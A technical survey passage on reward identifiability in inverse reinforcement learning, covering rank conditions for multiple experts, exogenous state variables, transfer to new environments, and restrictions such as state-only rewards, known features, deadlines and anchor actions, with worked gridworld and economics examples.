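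then satisfy D₁w₁ = D₂w₂. They cannot both be constant, because u is not, so the observer cannot recover the reward.

T_a u is the expected value of u in the next period if the agent takes action a now. Two levels of patience identify the reward if, for every non-constant function u of the state, the agent's choice of action changes this expected value in at least one state. The condition fails when the state includes an exogenous variable, such as the weather, because the agent's actions don't affect it.

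The car satisfies the condition if a broken-down car stays broken down until it goes to the garage. If the expected value of a function u does not depend on the owner's action, u must be equal for sound and worn cars, because a sound car stays sound after a garage visit but becomes worn with probability 0.1 after a month's driving. It must also be equal for sound and broken-down cars, because a broken-down car becomes sound at the garage and otherwise stays as it is. So u must be constant, and two owners who share a reward but have different known discount factors would reveal that reward.

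The discount factors themselves do not appear in the condition. With exact policies, 0.90 and 0.91 would serve as well as 0.1 and 0.9.

The calculation is simpler when one expert ignores the future. Suppose the second expert in the two-state example acts in environment 1, as the first does, but has a discount factor of zero. This expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(r(s,a)), and so stays with probability 6/11 in state 1 and 9/23 in state 2. In each state, the log of the odds of going rather than staying equals the difference in reward between the two actions: r(1,go) − r(1,stay) = ln(5/6) and r(2,go) − r(2,stay) = ln(14/9). This expert's choices don't show how rewards in one state compare with rewards in the other.

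The patient expert supplies that comparison. In state 1 this expert's log odds of going are ln(7/3), and immediate reward accounts for ln(5/6) of that. The rest, ln(14/5), must be the discounted advantage of being in state 2, so v₁(2) − v₁(1) is again 2 ln(14/5). The difference r(2,stay) − r(1,stay) is ln 6, as before.

Cao and colleagues ran a numerical test with two discount factors. They generated a random environment and reward with ten states and five actions, computed the exact policy of an expert with a discount factor of 0.95, and used an optimiser to search for a reward and value function that would reproduce it. From six random starting points, the optimiser matched the policy almost perfectly but did not find the true reward. When they added the policy of an expert with a discount factor of 0.25, the optimiser recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors roughly a tenth as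 large as before. They attribute the remaining errors to the optimisation algorithm, and solving the linear system directly would have avoided them.

### When three experts succeed and every pair fails

With K experts, the ambiguity is the intersection of all K shaping subspaces. An element of this intersection corresponds to functions w₁, …, w_K with

D₁w₁ = D₂w₂ = … = D_K w_K

We can put these equations into one matrix with K|S| columns. For each expert k after the first, it has a block of rows with D₁ in the columns for w₁, −D_k in the columns for w_k, and zeros elsewhere. The argument for two experts carries over unchanged: the kernel of the matrix has the same dimension as the intersection, so

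rank = K|S| − dim(U₁ ∩ … ∩ U_K)

The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank K|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues state this for three experts and describe how to extend the matrix for more experts.

For problems with a fixed number of periods, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) counts what the observer learns instead of what remains unknown. It defines an identifiable subspace for each environment, made up of the directions in which a change of reward would show in the expert's behaviour. The subspaces of several environments add up, and a direction that none of them covers stays unknown.

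An extra expert can therefore help even if no two of the experts are enough. Rolland and colleagues give an environment with three states and two actions that illustrates this, although they use it to make a different point. The table lists the probabilities of moving to states 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| Current state | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
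| 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

Under either action, the chance of moving to state 3 is 0.3 from state 1, 0.2 from state 2 and 0.5 from state 3. The action only affects how the remaining probability is split between states 1 and 2, so T_a − T_b has rank 1, where the discount condition requires 2. Every pair of discount factors fails because [D₁ D₂] has rank 4 instead of 5. But for any three different discount factors, the ranks that Rolland and colleagues report imply that the three-expert matrix has rank 8, which equals 3|S| − 1, so three experts recover the reward.

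We can see how this happens with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. For the expert with discount factor 0, D leaves every function unchanged, so the shaping subspace consists of all reward changes that depend only on the state. A shaping change w − γT_a w for one of the other experts depends only on the state if T_a w is the same for both actions, which means that w is a multiple of u plus a constant. Together, the experts with discount factors 0 and γ therefore leave only the multiples of u − γz undetermined, apart from constants. The table gives this remaining change for each γ.

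| Discount factor of the other expert | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.27 | −0.18 | 0.55 |

The gap between states 3 and 1 is 18 times the gap between states 2 and 1 in the first row, and about 9 times in the second. A multiple of one row can therefore equal a multiple of the other plus a constant only if both multiples are zero. With all three experts, the only ambiguity left in the reward is an additive constant.

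The agent cannot affect the chance of being in state 3 next period, but it can affect the chance for the period after, because the chance of moving to state 3 is 0.3 from state 1 and 0.2 from state 2. An expert who steers towards state 1 may like state 1 itself or the better chance of moving from there to state 3. The expert with discount factor 0 doesn't look ahead, so its behaviour doesn't help distinguish these motives. Each of the other two experts gives one equation that combines the motives in proportions that depend on the discount factor, and the two equations are enough to separate them.

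### Random environments and gridworlds

Rolland and colleagues checked the rank condition on randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. The matrix then has 90 rows and 36 columns, and identification requires a rank of 35. All 100 random seeds gave a rank of 35.

This result is less informative than it may seem. The rank falls below 35 only if certain polynomials in the transition probabilities are all zero. If one pair of environments passes, these polynomials are not all zero everywhere, so a pair drawn at random from a continuous distribution fails with probability zero. The experiment confirms that two experts are enough in an environment without special structure, but real environments do have structure, because most transitions are impossible and many actions have the same effect on some part of the state.

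In the second, more structured test, an agent moves on a ten-by-ten grid (100 states) by choosing up, down, left or right. The chosen move happens with probability 1 − α; otherwise, the agent moves to a random adjacent square. If the chosen move would leave the grid, the agent stays where it is. The reward depends on the square and includes a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left.

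Rolland and colleagues observed one expert with α = 0.4 and another with α = 0.2, both with a discount factor of 0.9. The rank condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. The same was true when they kept α fixed and varied the discount factor.

The walls explain why varying the discount factor works. The random moves do not depend on the action, so they cancel in T_a − T_a', leaving only the chosen moves. If a function u has the same expected value next period whatever the agent chooses, then u is equal on all the squares the agent can choose to move to from a given square. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, the neighbours of any square all have the opposite colour to it, so going from one square to the next shows that u is constant on the black squares and constant on the white squares. At a wall, the agent can choose between staying on its square, by pushing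 against the wall, and moving to a square of the other colour, so u has the same value on both colours and is constant on the whole grid.

Varying the noise works for the same reason. Write M_a for the matrix of chosen moves and N for the matrix of random ones, so that T_a = (1 − α)M_a + αN. In D₁w₁ = D₂w₂, the terms that depend on the action are the ones in which M_a multiplies the function (1 − α₁)w₁ − (1 − α₂)w₂. By the argument about the walls, this function is a constant c. Now let y = α₁w₁ − α₂w₂, so that w₁ − w₂ = c + y. The rest of the equation becomes

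y − γNy = −(1 − γ)c

and its only solution is y = −c. Hence w₁ = w₂ and (α₁ − α₂)w₁ = −c, which makes w₁ constant whenever the noise levels differ. There is nothing special about 0.4 and 0.2: any two different levels below 1 satisfy the rank condition on this grid.

Without walls, neither kind of variation would help. Suppose the grid wraps around, so that an agent leaving one side reappears on the opposite side. Every move, chosen or random, then takes the agent to a square of the other colour. Let u be 1 on black squares and −1 on white ones. Under every action and every noise level, T_a u = −u, so Du = (1 + γ)u, and u is in the shaping subspace of every expert. An observer therefore cannot learn whether the experts prefer black squares to white ones by adding more experts with any discount factors or noise levels, because the colour changes every period whatever they do.

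## Exogenous variables, and transfer without full recovery

The colour of the agent's square on the wrap-around grid is an exogenous variable, a part of the state that the agent's actions cannot affect. Such variables are common in practice, and include the weather for a car owner, customer demand for a shopkeeper and the stock market for an investor. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes an exogenous variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant.

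### Why more experts do not help

Suppose an exogenous variable e takes m values, and its next value depends only on its current one. Let P_k(e'|e) be the probability that e changes to e' in expert k's environment. These probabilities may differ between experts, and e may influence the rest of the state, as rain makes a car rust.

Choose any function f(e) and add it to the reward for every action. This leaves expert k's behaviour unchanged if f lies in the shaping subspace U_k, so we need a function w with D_k w = f. Try a w that depends only on e. Its expected next value then also depends only on e, and the requirement becomes

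w(e) − γ_k Σ_e' P_k(e'|e) w(e') = f(e)

These are m linear equations in m unknowns. The left-hand side is injective in w for the same reason that D is injective, so the equations have a solution for every f. Hence f lies in U_k. This holds for every expert, whatever the discount factor and the probabilities P_k, so all functions of e lie in the intersection of the shaping subspaces.

The function w is the expected discounted sum of f that the expert collects. The expert's actions cannot change this sum, so it gives the expert no reason to act differently.

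The functions of e form a space of m dimensions, one of which is the harmless constant. The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of exogenous variables. If the weather has three values and the fuel price has ten, and the owner influences neither, then any function of the pair is undetectable, and these functions form a space of 30 dimensions.

Only the part of the reward that depends on e alone is certain to be unrecoverable. An owner who dislikes driving in the rain may take the car to the garage more often in rainy months, and observers can learn from that, but not whether the owner likes rainy months as such.

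In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) prove that when a reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a remainder, and the problem has a fixed number of periods, any policy that is optimal for the remainder is optimal for the whole reward. Designers can therefore let a learning agent ignore the exogenous part, and for the same reason the agent's behaviour carries no information about that part.

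### A coin flip in the two-state example

Suppose that in the two-state example someone flips a fair coin each period, and the expert sees the result before acting. There are now four states, one for each combination of original state and coin result. Identification requires the 8×8 matrix [D₁ D₂] to have rank 7. Since the coin has two values, the intersection of U₁ and U₂ has at least two dimensions, so the rank is at most 6.

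The actual rank is 5. As in the original example, the equations for staying imply w₁ = w₂, and we can call the common function w. Write w̄(1) and w̄(2) for the averages of w over heads and tails in each state. The equations for going then reduce to

w̄(2)/2 = w̄(1)/4 + w̄(2)/4

or w̄(1) = w̄(2). This is one condition on four numbers, so three dimensions remain. Two of them are the functions of the coin. The third is a preference for heads over tails that applies only in state 1. It is undetectable because the expert has to choose where to go before seeing the next flip, and over the two results the preference averages to zero. If the coin tended to repeat its last result, an expert with this preference would head for state 1 after seeing heads, and the rank would be 6.

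### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

An observer who wants to predict behaviour may not need the missing part of the reward. For example, if an expert likes a coin to land heads but cannot control the coin in the new environment either, not knowing about this preference will not make the observer's predictions there less accurate.

Suppose the observer has watched experts 1 and 2 and wants to predict the behaviour of an expert with the same reward in environment 3. The compatible rewards are r + x, where r is the true reward and x is any element of U₁ ∩ U₂. In environment 3, r + x leads to the same policy as r exactly when x is potential shaping there, which means that x lies in U₃. So every compatible reward gives the optimal policy in environment 3 if and only if

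U₁ ∩ U₂ ⊆ U₃

A computer can check this by comparing dimensions, because the inclusion holds exactly when U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ U₃ has the same dimension as U₁ ∩ U₂. Write M for the three-expert matrix from the previous section. The two dimensions are 3|S| − rank M and 2|S| − rank [D₁ D₂], so the condition is

rank M = rank [D₁ D₂] + |S|

This is Rolland and colleagues' theorem on transfer. The left-hand side is never smaller than the right, and any excess is the number of dimensions of ambiguity that matter in environment 3. In their interpretation, transfer succeeds when observing a third expert in environment 3 would reveal nothing more about the reward. The observer can check this before collecting any demonstrations, as with the rank condition. With more than two observed experts, the intersection of all their shaping subspaces replaces U₁ ∩ U₂.

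The condition can fail if a variable that was exogenous for the observed experts comes under the expert's control. Suppose that in environment 3 the expert moves between states 1 and 2 as in environment 1, but going always turns the coin to heads and staying always turns it to tails. The expert also receives an extra ln 4 in every period with heads. Experts who face a fair coin never reveal this bonus, so an observer might set it to zero and predict that the expert will go with probability 0.70 in state 1 and 0.36 in state 2. The actual probabilities are 0.81 and 0.55.

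Villin and colleagues show how such a failure affects a reward estimated from finite data. They bound the loss from using that reward in a new environment by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second is a bias from reward directions that affect behaviour in the new environment but that none of the observed environments reveal, so more demonstrations in the same environments do not reduce it. The bias vanishes when the identifiable subspace of the new environment lies within the sum of the identifiable subspaces of the observed environments, which is the inclusion above stated in terms of orthogonal complements. When the inclusion only nearly holds, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the transfer error using principal angles, which measure how far apart two subspaces are.

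### Forecasts from one expert

With one observed expert, the transfer condition is U₁ ⊆ U₃. Both subspaces have dimension |S|, so they must be equal. Economists have an equivalent condition, which Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, express with an anchor action J. If the observer changes the assumed reward for J by some function y of the state, the reward for action a that fits the expert's policy changes by A_a y, where

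A_a = (I − γT_a)(I − γT_J)⁻¹

A forecast for new transition probabilities or a new discount factor is identified if and only if every A_a is the same in both environments. The result for transition probabilities is credited to Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) and to Norets and Tang (2014).

In the two-state example without the coin, we can take staying as the anchor action. Its transition matrix is the identity and γ is 1/2, so A_go = 2I − T_go. Any change in where the go action leads therefore changes A_go, and an observer who has seen only environment 1 cannot reliably predict behaviour in environment 2.

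One expert can be enough to predict the effect of changing the reward. If the garage changes its price by an amount that the observer knows in units of reward, the observer adds the same change g to every compatible reward. Two compatible rewards r and r + x then become r + g and r + x + g. These still differ by x, which is potential shaping in the unchanged environment, so they predict the same behaviour. One expert may not be enough if the price changes by 10 per cent, because that change multiplies a quantity that the observer has not identified.

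Kalouptsidi and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a model of US farmland, in which owners decide whether to plant crops. They estimated it once with some of the costs of switching between land uses set to zero, and once with land resale prices as additional evidence about those costs. Both versions predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. When they raised the cost of replanting, as a fertiliser tax would, the two versions predicted different responses, some of them in opposite directions. The resale data led them to reject the assumption that those switching costs were zero.

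Some recent work on transfer from a single environment relies on a similar assumption. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) let the new environment differ in its transition probabilities, discount factor and temperature. They select one reward by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, then bound the error in estimating the resulting behaviour from finite data. These bounds do not cover the error from fixing the wrong average. The worst forecast in the two-state example came from a choice of this kind, setting the reward for staying to zero.

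### Predicting an expert with a different discount factor

Suppose two observed experts face the same transition probabilities but have different discount factors, and the observer wants to predict the behaviour of a third expert with yet another discount factor. The observer can do this if the first two experts identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can also do it without identifying the reward if some action a₀ commutes with every other action. This means that taking a₀ and then a leads to the same distribution over states as taking a and then a₀ (T_a₀ T_a = T_a T_a₀ for every a). An action that leaves every state unchanged always satisfies this condition. In environment 1 with the coin, staying also satisfies it, even though the coin changes.

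To see why this is enough, recall that with two discount factors, the ambiguity comes from functions u whose expected value next period, z = T_a u, is the same under every action. If a₀ commutes with every action, then

T_a z = T_a T_a₀ u = T_a₀ T_a u = T_a₀ z

so the expected value of z is also the same under every action. Repeating the step shows that the expert cannot influence the expected value of u at any future date. The reward changes compatible with both observed experts are combinations of u, z and T_a z, so they depend only on the state, and the expert cannot influence their expected values either. From a given starting state, such a change has the same discounted total under every plan, whatever the discount factor. It is therefore potential shaping for the third expert too.

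The three-state example in the previous section has no such action, and Rolland and colleagues constructed it to show that transfer can fail without one. Transfer would require the three-expert matrix to have rank 4 + 3 = 7, but its rank is 8.

With observed discount factors of 0 and 0.5, the undetermined reward change raises the reward in state 3 and gives 0.05 less reward in state 1 than in state 2. The chance of moving to state 3 is higher from state 1, however, and at a discount factor of 0.5 these effects cancel exactly, so the change is undetectable. At 0.9 the higher chance of reaching state 3 outweighs the lower immediate reward, so an observer who wrongly includes this change in the reward predicts too much steering towards state 1.

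Commutativity is sufficient but not necessary. On the walled grid, an agent in the top row that tries to move up and then moves down ends one square lower, while one that moves down and then up returns to where it started. Opposite moves therefore do not commute, but two discount factors still identify the reward and so allow transfer to any third discount factor.

### The windy gridworld

Rolland and colleagues tested transfer on a ten-by-ten grid with wind. In each period the agent makes its chosen move, subject to the same noise as before, and then the wind pushes it one more square. The state consists of the agent's square and one of four wind directions, so there are 400 states. Each period's wind is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, so it is exogenous.

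The experts differed in their wind distributions. Adding experts reduced the ambiguity in the reward until there were four, and further experts made no difference. The reward recovered from four experts was not the true one, but a policy trained on it under a new wind distribution matched the policy trained on the true reward. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed is linked to the number of wind directions.

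We can derive this link if the wind recorded in the current state is the one that pushes the agent. Let p_k(d) be the probability of wind direction d for expert k, and write v̄_k(i) = Σ_d p_k(d) v_k(i,d) for the average of v_k over the wind on square i. Suppose v₁ and v_k produce the same reward change. Then, whatever the action, v₁ − v_k equals γ times the expected value of v̄₁ − v̄_k on the next square. As on the plain grid, the walls force v̄₁ − v̄_k to be constant, so v₁ and v_k also differ by a constant. It follows that

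Σ_d (p₁(d) − p_k(d)) v₁(i,d)

has the same value on all 100 squares, which amounts to 99 equations. If the wind distributions are sufficiently varied, the ambiguity therefore falls from 400 dimensions with one expert to 301, 202 and 103 with two, three and four. A fifth expert adds nothing. The differences p₁ − p_k each sum to zero over the four directions, and at most three such vectors can be linearly independent.

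With four experts, the remaining functions v₁ have the form g(i) + f(d), a function of the square plus a function of the wind. A new wind distribution changes only the average of f, which is a constant, so the recovered reward transfers to every wind distribution. It does not transfer to a new discount factor, because the potential shaping produced by g depends on the discount factor.

In another test, Rolland and colleagues gave two experts the same wind distribution and different discount factors. The recovered reward transferred to a third discount factor, even though the moves do not commute. The same calculation shows that the two experts determine the reward up to changes that depend on the square and the wind and have the same average over the wind on every square. An agent that must choose its next square before knowing the next wind cannot gain from such a change, whatever its discount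 factor, so the reward transfers.

### The investment model

The second test of transfer with an exogenous variable used the Strebulaev–Whited model from corporate finance. A firm decides each period how much to invest. Its state consists of its capital, which depends on past investment, and its productivity, which varies randomly and is exogenous. Rolland and colleagues divided capital and productivity into 20 levels each, which gives 400 states, and allowed 20 investment rates.

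The two observed experts had productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The two-expert matrix had rank 552, but identification requires rank 799. The intersection of the shaping subspaces therefore has 800 − 552 = 248 dimensions. Functions of productivity alone account for only 20 of these, so most of the ambiguity concerns rewards that also depend on capital. The two environments have the same law for capital and differ only in the volatility of productivity, which limits what we can learn by comparing them.

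The transfer condition nevertheless held for a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6, fifteen times the larger of the two observed values. In that environment, the policy trained on the recovered reward matched the policy trained on the true reward. The reward itself becomes identifiable once the observer knows three features it is built from.

Economists often make forecasts of this kind. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite Allan Collard-Wexler's 2013 study of how demand volatility affects the ready-mix concrete industry. They show that, in general, data from a single environment do not identify such a forecast unless the economist restricts the form of the reward. The forecast is identified if the exogenous variable enters the reward only through a known function, multiplied by coefficients that the data can determine. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues needed no such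 restriction to predict behaviour, because they observed a second expert at a different level of volatility.

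## Restricting the reward so that fewer experts are enough

An observer can use knowledge of the reward's form instead of finding another expert. For example, the observer may know that the car owner cares only about the car's condition, or that a firm maximises profit.

Let C be the set of changes that keep a reward in the assumed form. If two rewards of that form fit one expert's policy, their difference lies in both C and the expert's shaping subspace U. The observer can therefore recover the reward up to a constant if and only if U ∩ C contains only constants. The condition for two experts is the same, with U₂ in place of C.

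Restricting the form of the reward, however, replaces evidence from a second expert's policy with an assumption. If the assumption is false, there may be no reward of the assumed form that fits the observed policy, and the observer will discover the mistake. But there may also be exactly one that fits perfectly, in which case the observer will recover a unique but wrong reward.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

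Suppose the reward depends only on the state. All actions in a state then earn the same immediate reward, so if the expert prefers one of them, the reason must lie in the future. Pick any action a₀ for comparison. The difference in Q between a and a₀ becomes

λ log π(a|s) − λ log π(a₀|s) = γ Σ_s' [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a₀)] v(s')

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the policy if and only if some function v satisfies these equations for every state and action. The reward is then λ log π + Dv, which does not depend on the action. There are |S|(|A| − 1) equations and |S| unknowns, so with three or more actions, no state-only reward fits most policies.

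Two solutions v differ by a function w with (T_a − T_a₀)w = 0 for every action a. The reward is therefore unique up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions that all these matrices map to zero. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is also the condition for identifying a general reward from two discount factors. The two conditions are the same because C equals the shaping subspace of an expert with discount factor 0. That expert would choose all actions equally often if the reward were state-only, so assuming a state-only reward amounts to assuming that we have watched such an expert choose at random.

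In environment 1 of the two-state example, T_go − T_stay maps only constants to zero, so at most one state-only reward can fit, up to a constant. None does, because the odds of going from state 1 require v(2) − v(1) to be 2 ln(7/3), about 1.69, while the odds of going from state 2 require it to be 2 ln(9/5), about 1.18. The observer correctly concludes that the reward depends on the action.

A different expert could mislead the observer. Suppose that staying earns nothing in either state, while going earns ln 64 in state 1 and −ln 64 in state 2. In environment 1, this expert goes with probability 8/9 in state 1 and 1/9 in state 2. The test now succeeds, because both states require v(2) − v(1) = 2 ln 8. The observer infers that being in state 2 is worth ln 64 more per period than being in state 1, although the expert doesn't care which state it stays in. The observer then predicts that in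 environment 2 the expert will go with probability 4/5 in state 1, but the actual probability is 16/17.

When no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares, which makes the resulting reward depend on the action as little as possible. This is useful if errors in the estimated policy are what rule out an exact solution, but least squares also produces an answer when the true reward does depend on the action.

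### Linked states

If transitions are deterministic, the observer can use a graph to check whether the reward is unique. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The equation (T_a − T_a₀)w = 0 then means that, from any given state, a and a₀ lead to states where w has the same value. So w is constant on each group of linked states, and a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

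The two states of environment 1 are linked, since an agent in state 1 can stay there or go to state 2. On the wrap-around grid without noise, a square's neighbours all have the same colour, so black squares are never linked to white ones. Even an observer who knows that the reward is state-only therefore cannot learn whether the expert prefers black squares to white ones.

With random transitions, the same graph test works if, in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent next-state distributions equals the number of possible next states. The observer can then combine the equations for different actions to isolate each next state, as if transitions were deterministic. Environment 2 meets this requirement, with two independent actions and two next states.

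This requirement corrects an earlier result by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) about adversarial IRL. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learning agent. The classifier uses the score g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where g is meant to become the reward and h the value function. They prove that g equals the reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic and the environment satisfies a condition on links between states. Cao and colleagues object that the theorem does not state precisely what the actions must make possible, and that it is false on some readings.

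In the two-state example with the coin, the expert can reach all four combinations of state and coin result from state 1 within one step, so all four are linked. But the expert has only two actions for four possible next states and cannot influence the coin, so a reward for heads remains undetectable.

Kang shows that the adversarial training itself contributes little to identification. If the training succeeds completely in a deterministic environment, the score equals log π(a|s), which an observer who knows the policy already has. Only the links and the assumption of a state-only reward together determine how the score splits into reward and value. If g may depend on the action, every potential gives another valid split.

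The assumption can still help with transfer. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A reward learned by an imitation method failed completely, while an agent trained on the adversarial reward learned to crawl. Rawat and Rust add that state-only rewards are rare in economics, where what people choose usually affects what they pay.

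### Rewards built from known features

A less drastic restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. The observer then has to find d numbers instead of |S||A|. The features form the columns of a matrix F with one row per state-action pair, and we assume that these columns are linearly independent. C is the set of all linear combinations of the columns.

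Rolland and colleagues give the condition for two experts. They take the matrix for three experts and replace the third expert's D₃ with F, so that the rows are [D₁ D₂ 0] followed by [D₁ 0 F]. By the same argument as before, its rank is

2|S| + d − dim(U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ C)

If some combination of the features is constant, identifying the reward up to a constant requires a rank of 2|S| + d − 1. If no combination is constant, a rank of 2|S| + d is enough to recover the reward exactly, because adding a constant would break the assumed form. For one expert, the matrix is [D₁ F], and |S| replaces 2|S| in both ranks.

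They applied this to the investment model, in which two experts leave 248 dimensions of the reward undetermined if the reward is unrestricted. The three features are the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment, and their true weights are 1, 1 and −1. With 400 states, the matrix had rank 803 = 2·400 + 3, and the algorithm recovered the reward exactly.

This success seems to depend on the approximation of capital by 20 levels. Write k for capital, δ for its rate of depreciation and i for investment, so that next period's capital is k' = (1 − δ)k + i. Potential shaping with the potential k changes the reward by

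k − γk' = k − γ(1 − δ)k − γi

The right-hand side is a combination of two of the features, capital after depreciation and investment, and is the same for both experts, who differ only in the volatility of productivity. The rank could therefore be at most 802 if the grid followed the law for capital exactly. A firm that values its existing capital more and finds investment correspondingly more expensive would behave the same way, whatever the volatility. The last unit of rank must come from where the grid departs from the law, which is an unreliable basis for inference about real firms. Two firms with different discount factors would remove the ambiguity without relying on the grid, because the change above depends on γ.

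The list of features can also be wrong. If the firm dislikes rapid change and the list has no feature for this, the estimated weights may shift to compensate. An observer who knows the policies exactly would usually notice the omission, because the 803 unknowns have to satisfy thousands of equations.

### One expert with a deadline

If the reward is time-homogeneous, meaning it stays the same throughout, changes in an expert's behaviour as a known end date approaches can take the place of additional experts. For example, a shopkeeper whose lease ends on a known date will restock differently in the last week than a year earlier.

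Suppose that nothing has value after the deadline. In the last period the expert has no future to consider, and so behaves like an expert with discount factor 0. One period earlier, the expert looks one step ahead. In environment 1 of the two-state example, the expert goes from state 1 with probability 5/11 in the last period and 0.71 in the period before. The immediate rewards are the same in both periods, so the increase in the log odds, ½ ln(92/11), must be the discounted advantage of starting the last period in state 2. Hence the last-period values differ by ln(92/11), and

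r(2,stay) − r(1,stay) = ln(9/23) − ln(6/11) + ln(92/11) = ln 6

where 9/23 and 6/11 are the last-period probabilities of staying. Two periods of one expert's behaviour are enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

If the observer knows the policy in every state, a reward change that does not affect the policy in the last period must be a function u of the state alone. For the change not to affect the period before, the expected value T_a u must be the same for every action, which is also the condition for two discount factors. Going back another period, the expected value of u two steps ahead must also be independent of the actions. One expert with three periods left therefore reveals the reward in the three-state environment where every pair of discount factors fails to.

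Often every run starts in the same state, and the expert cannot be in every state in every period. Cao and colleagues give two conditions for this case, full access and full action-rank. Full access means that the agent can be in any state at the last decision. Each fixed sequence of actions gives a vector of the expected discounted time that the agent spends in each of the |S| states. Full action-rank means that these vectors span all |S| dimensions.

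These conditions suffice because the last-period policy determines the reward up to one unknown number per state, the value at the last decision, and each sequence of actions gives a linear equation for these unknowns. The coefficients are the discounted times spent in each state. If the reward at the deadline is known, full access and full action-rank identify the reward up to a constant. If there is full access but not full action-rank, the reward is not identifiable.

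*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) analysed deterministic environments with no reward at the deadline, and Cao and colleagues extended its result to random transitions. In the deterministic case without discounting, λ times the log probability of a whole sequence of choices equals its total reward minus a constant shared by all sequences. The observer can therefore compare total rewards, and solve for the individual rewards if the sequences visit the states in sufficiently different proportions.

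Cao and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has three states, a horizon of seven periods and no discounting. The agent can move from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The table lists three of the possible paths from A.

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

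Suppose for simplicity that the reward depends only on the state. The path ending in B visits B once more and C once less than the path at the top of the table, so the ratio of their probabilities gives r(B) − r(C). Comparing it with the path that never visits C gives r(A) − r(C) in the same way. If the two actions in A earned different rewards, the last-period policy would show the difference.

The number seven comes from a general bound. Suppose the starting state lies on two cycles whose lengths R and R' have no common factor, and the agent can reach every state within d steps. Cao and colleagues prove that d + RR' periods are then enough. Here the cycles have lengths 2 and 3, and d is 1. The bound is not tight, because five periods give full access and full action-rank in this example, and four are enough if the discount factor is between 0 and 1. When the agent can stay in the starting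 state, d + 1 periods are enough, which gives two for environment 1.

Cycle lengths matter in cases like the wrap-around grid, where an agent that starts on a black square is always on a black square after an even number of moves, so full access fails for every horizon. Deadlines also require more data, since the observer needs many complete runs to estimate the policy in each period, while a single long record could be enough for an expert without a deadline.

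*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) uses linear algebra to characterise several notions of identifiability for finite horizons, and allows the observer to add known features. It stacks the equations for all T periods into one system, whose unknowns are the reward and the values in each period. If the observer knows the policy everywhere and the reward is time-homogeneous, the same kernel argument as for several experts shows that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the system has rank |S||A| + T|S| − 1. With d features, d replaces |S||A|, and the −1 disappears if no combination of the features is constant.

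### Rewards that change over time

If the reward can differ in every period, a deadline no longer helps, because each period adds its own unknown values. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) replace the assumption of a constant reward with a preference for simple explanations.

In one version, the goal is to find the reward sequence with the fewest switches. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending the current interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour in it, and then starts a new interval. The paper proves that this finds the smallest possible number of switches in polynomial time. One step in the proof mistakenly changes the reward in only one period of an interval where the reward is supposed to be constant. Adding the same potential shaping in every period of the interval fixes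 this. The fix also shows that uncertainty about the reward in a later interval can carry over to earlier intervals as potential shaping.

The other version assumes that a few unknown features generate the rewards in all periods. If the rewards form the columns of a matrix, the rank of that matrix is the number of features needed. Minimising the rank is hard, so the method instead minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute.

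In tests on a five-by-five grid with 50 periods, the algorithm found all five switches in each of ten random problems when it was given the exact policy. With estimated policies, it needed 8 million recorded runs to do the same. It found an average of 3.5 switches from a million runs and 1.1 from 200,000. The algorithm is designed to choose a simpler history when the data are too noisy to rule one out, so finding few switches is weak evidence that the expert's aims were stable.

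Transfer tests of the feature version used two grids with changed dynamics and scored each predicted policy by the average log-likelihood of runs generated with the true reward. In a grid with added barriers, the recovered reward scored −1.252, close to the true reward's −1.250. Two earlier IRL methods, which selected rewards using unsuitable assumptions, scored −1.324 and −1.355, both worse than the −1.285 from copying the old policy unchanged, without using any reward.

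### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists restrict the reward with an anchor action, or reference action, a₀. Once they fix its reward in every state, one expert is always enough. Writing r = λ log π + Dv for the reference action and rearranging gives

v(s) = r(s,a₀) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a₀) v(s')

Everything on the right except v is known, and Kang proves that the equation has exactly one solution. This solution gives the reward of every other action, with no free constant. Any nonzero change in U would change the reference action's reward in at least one state.

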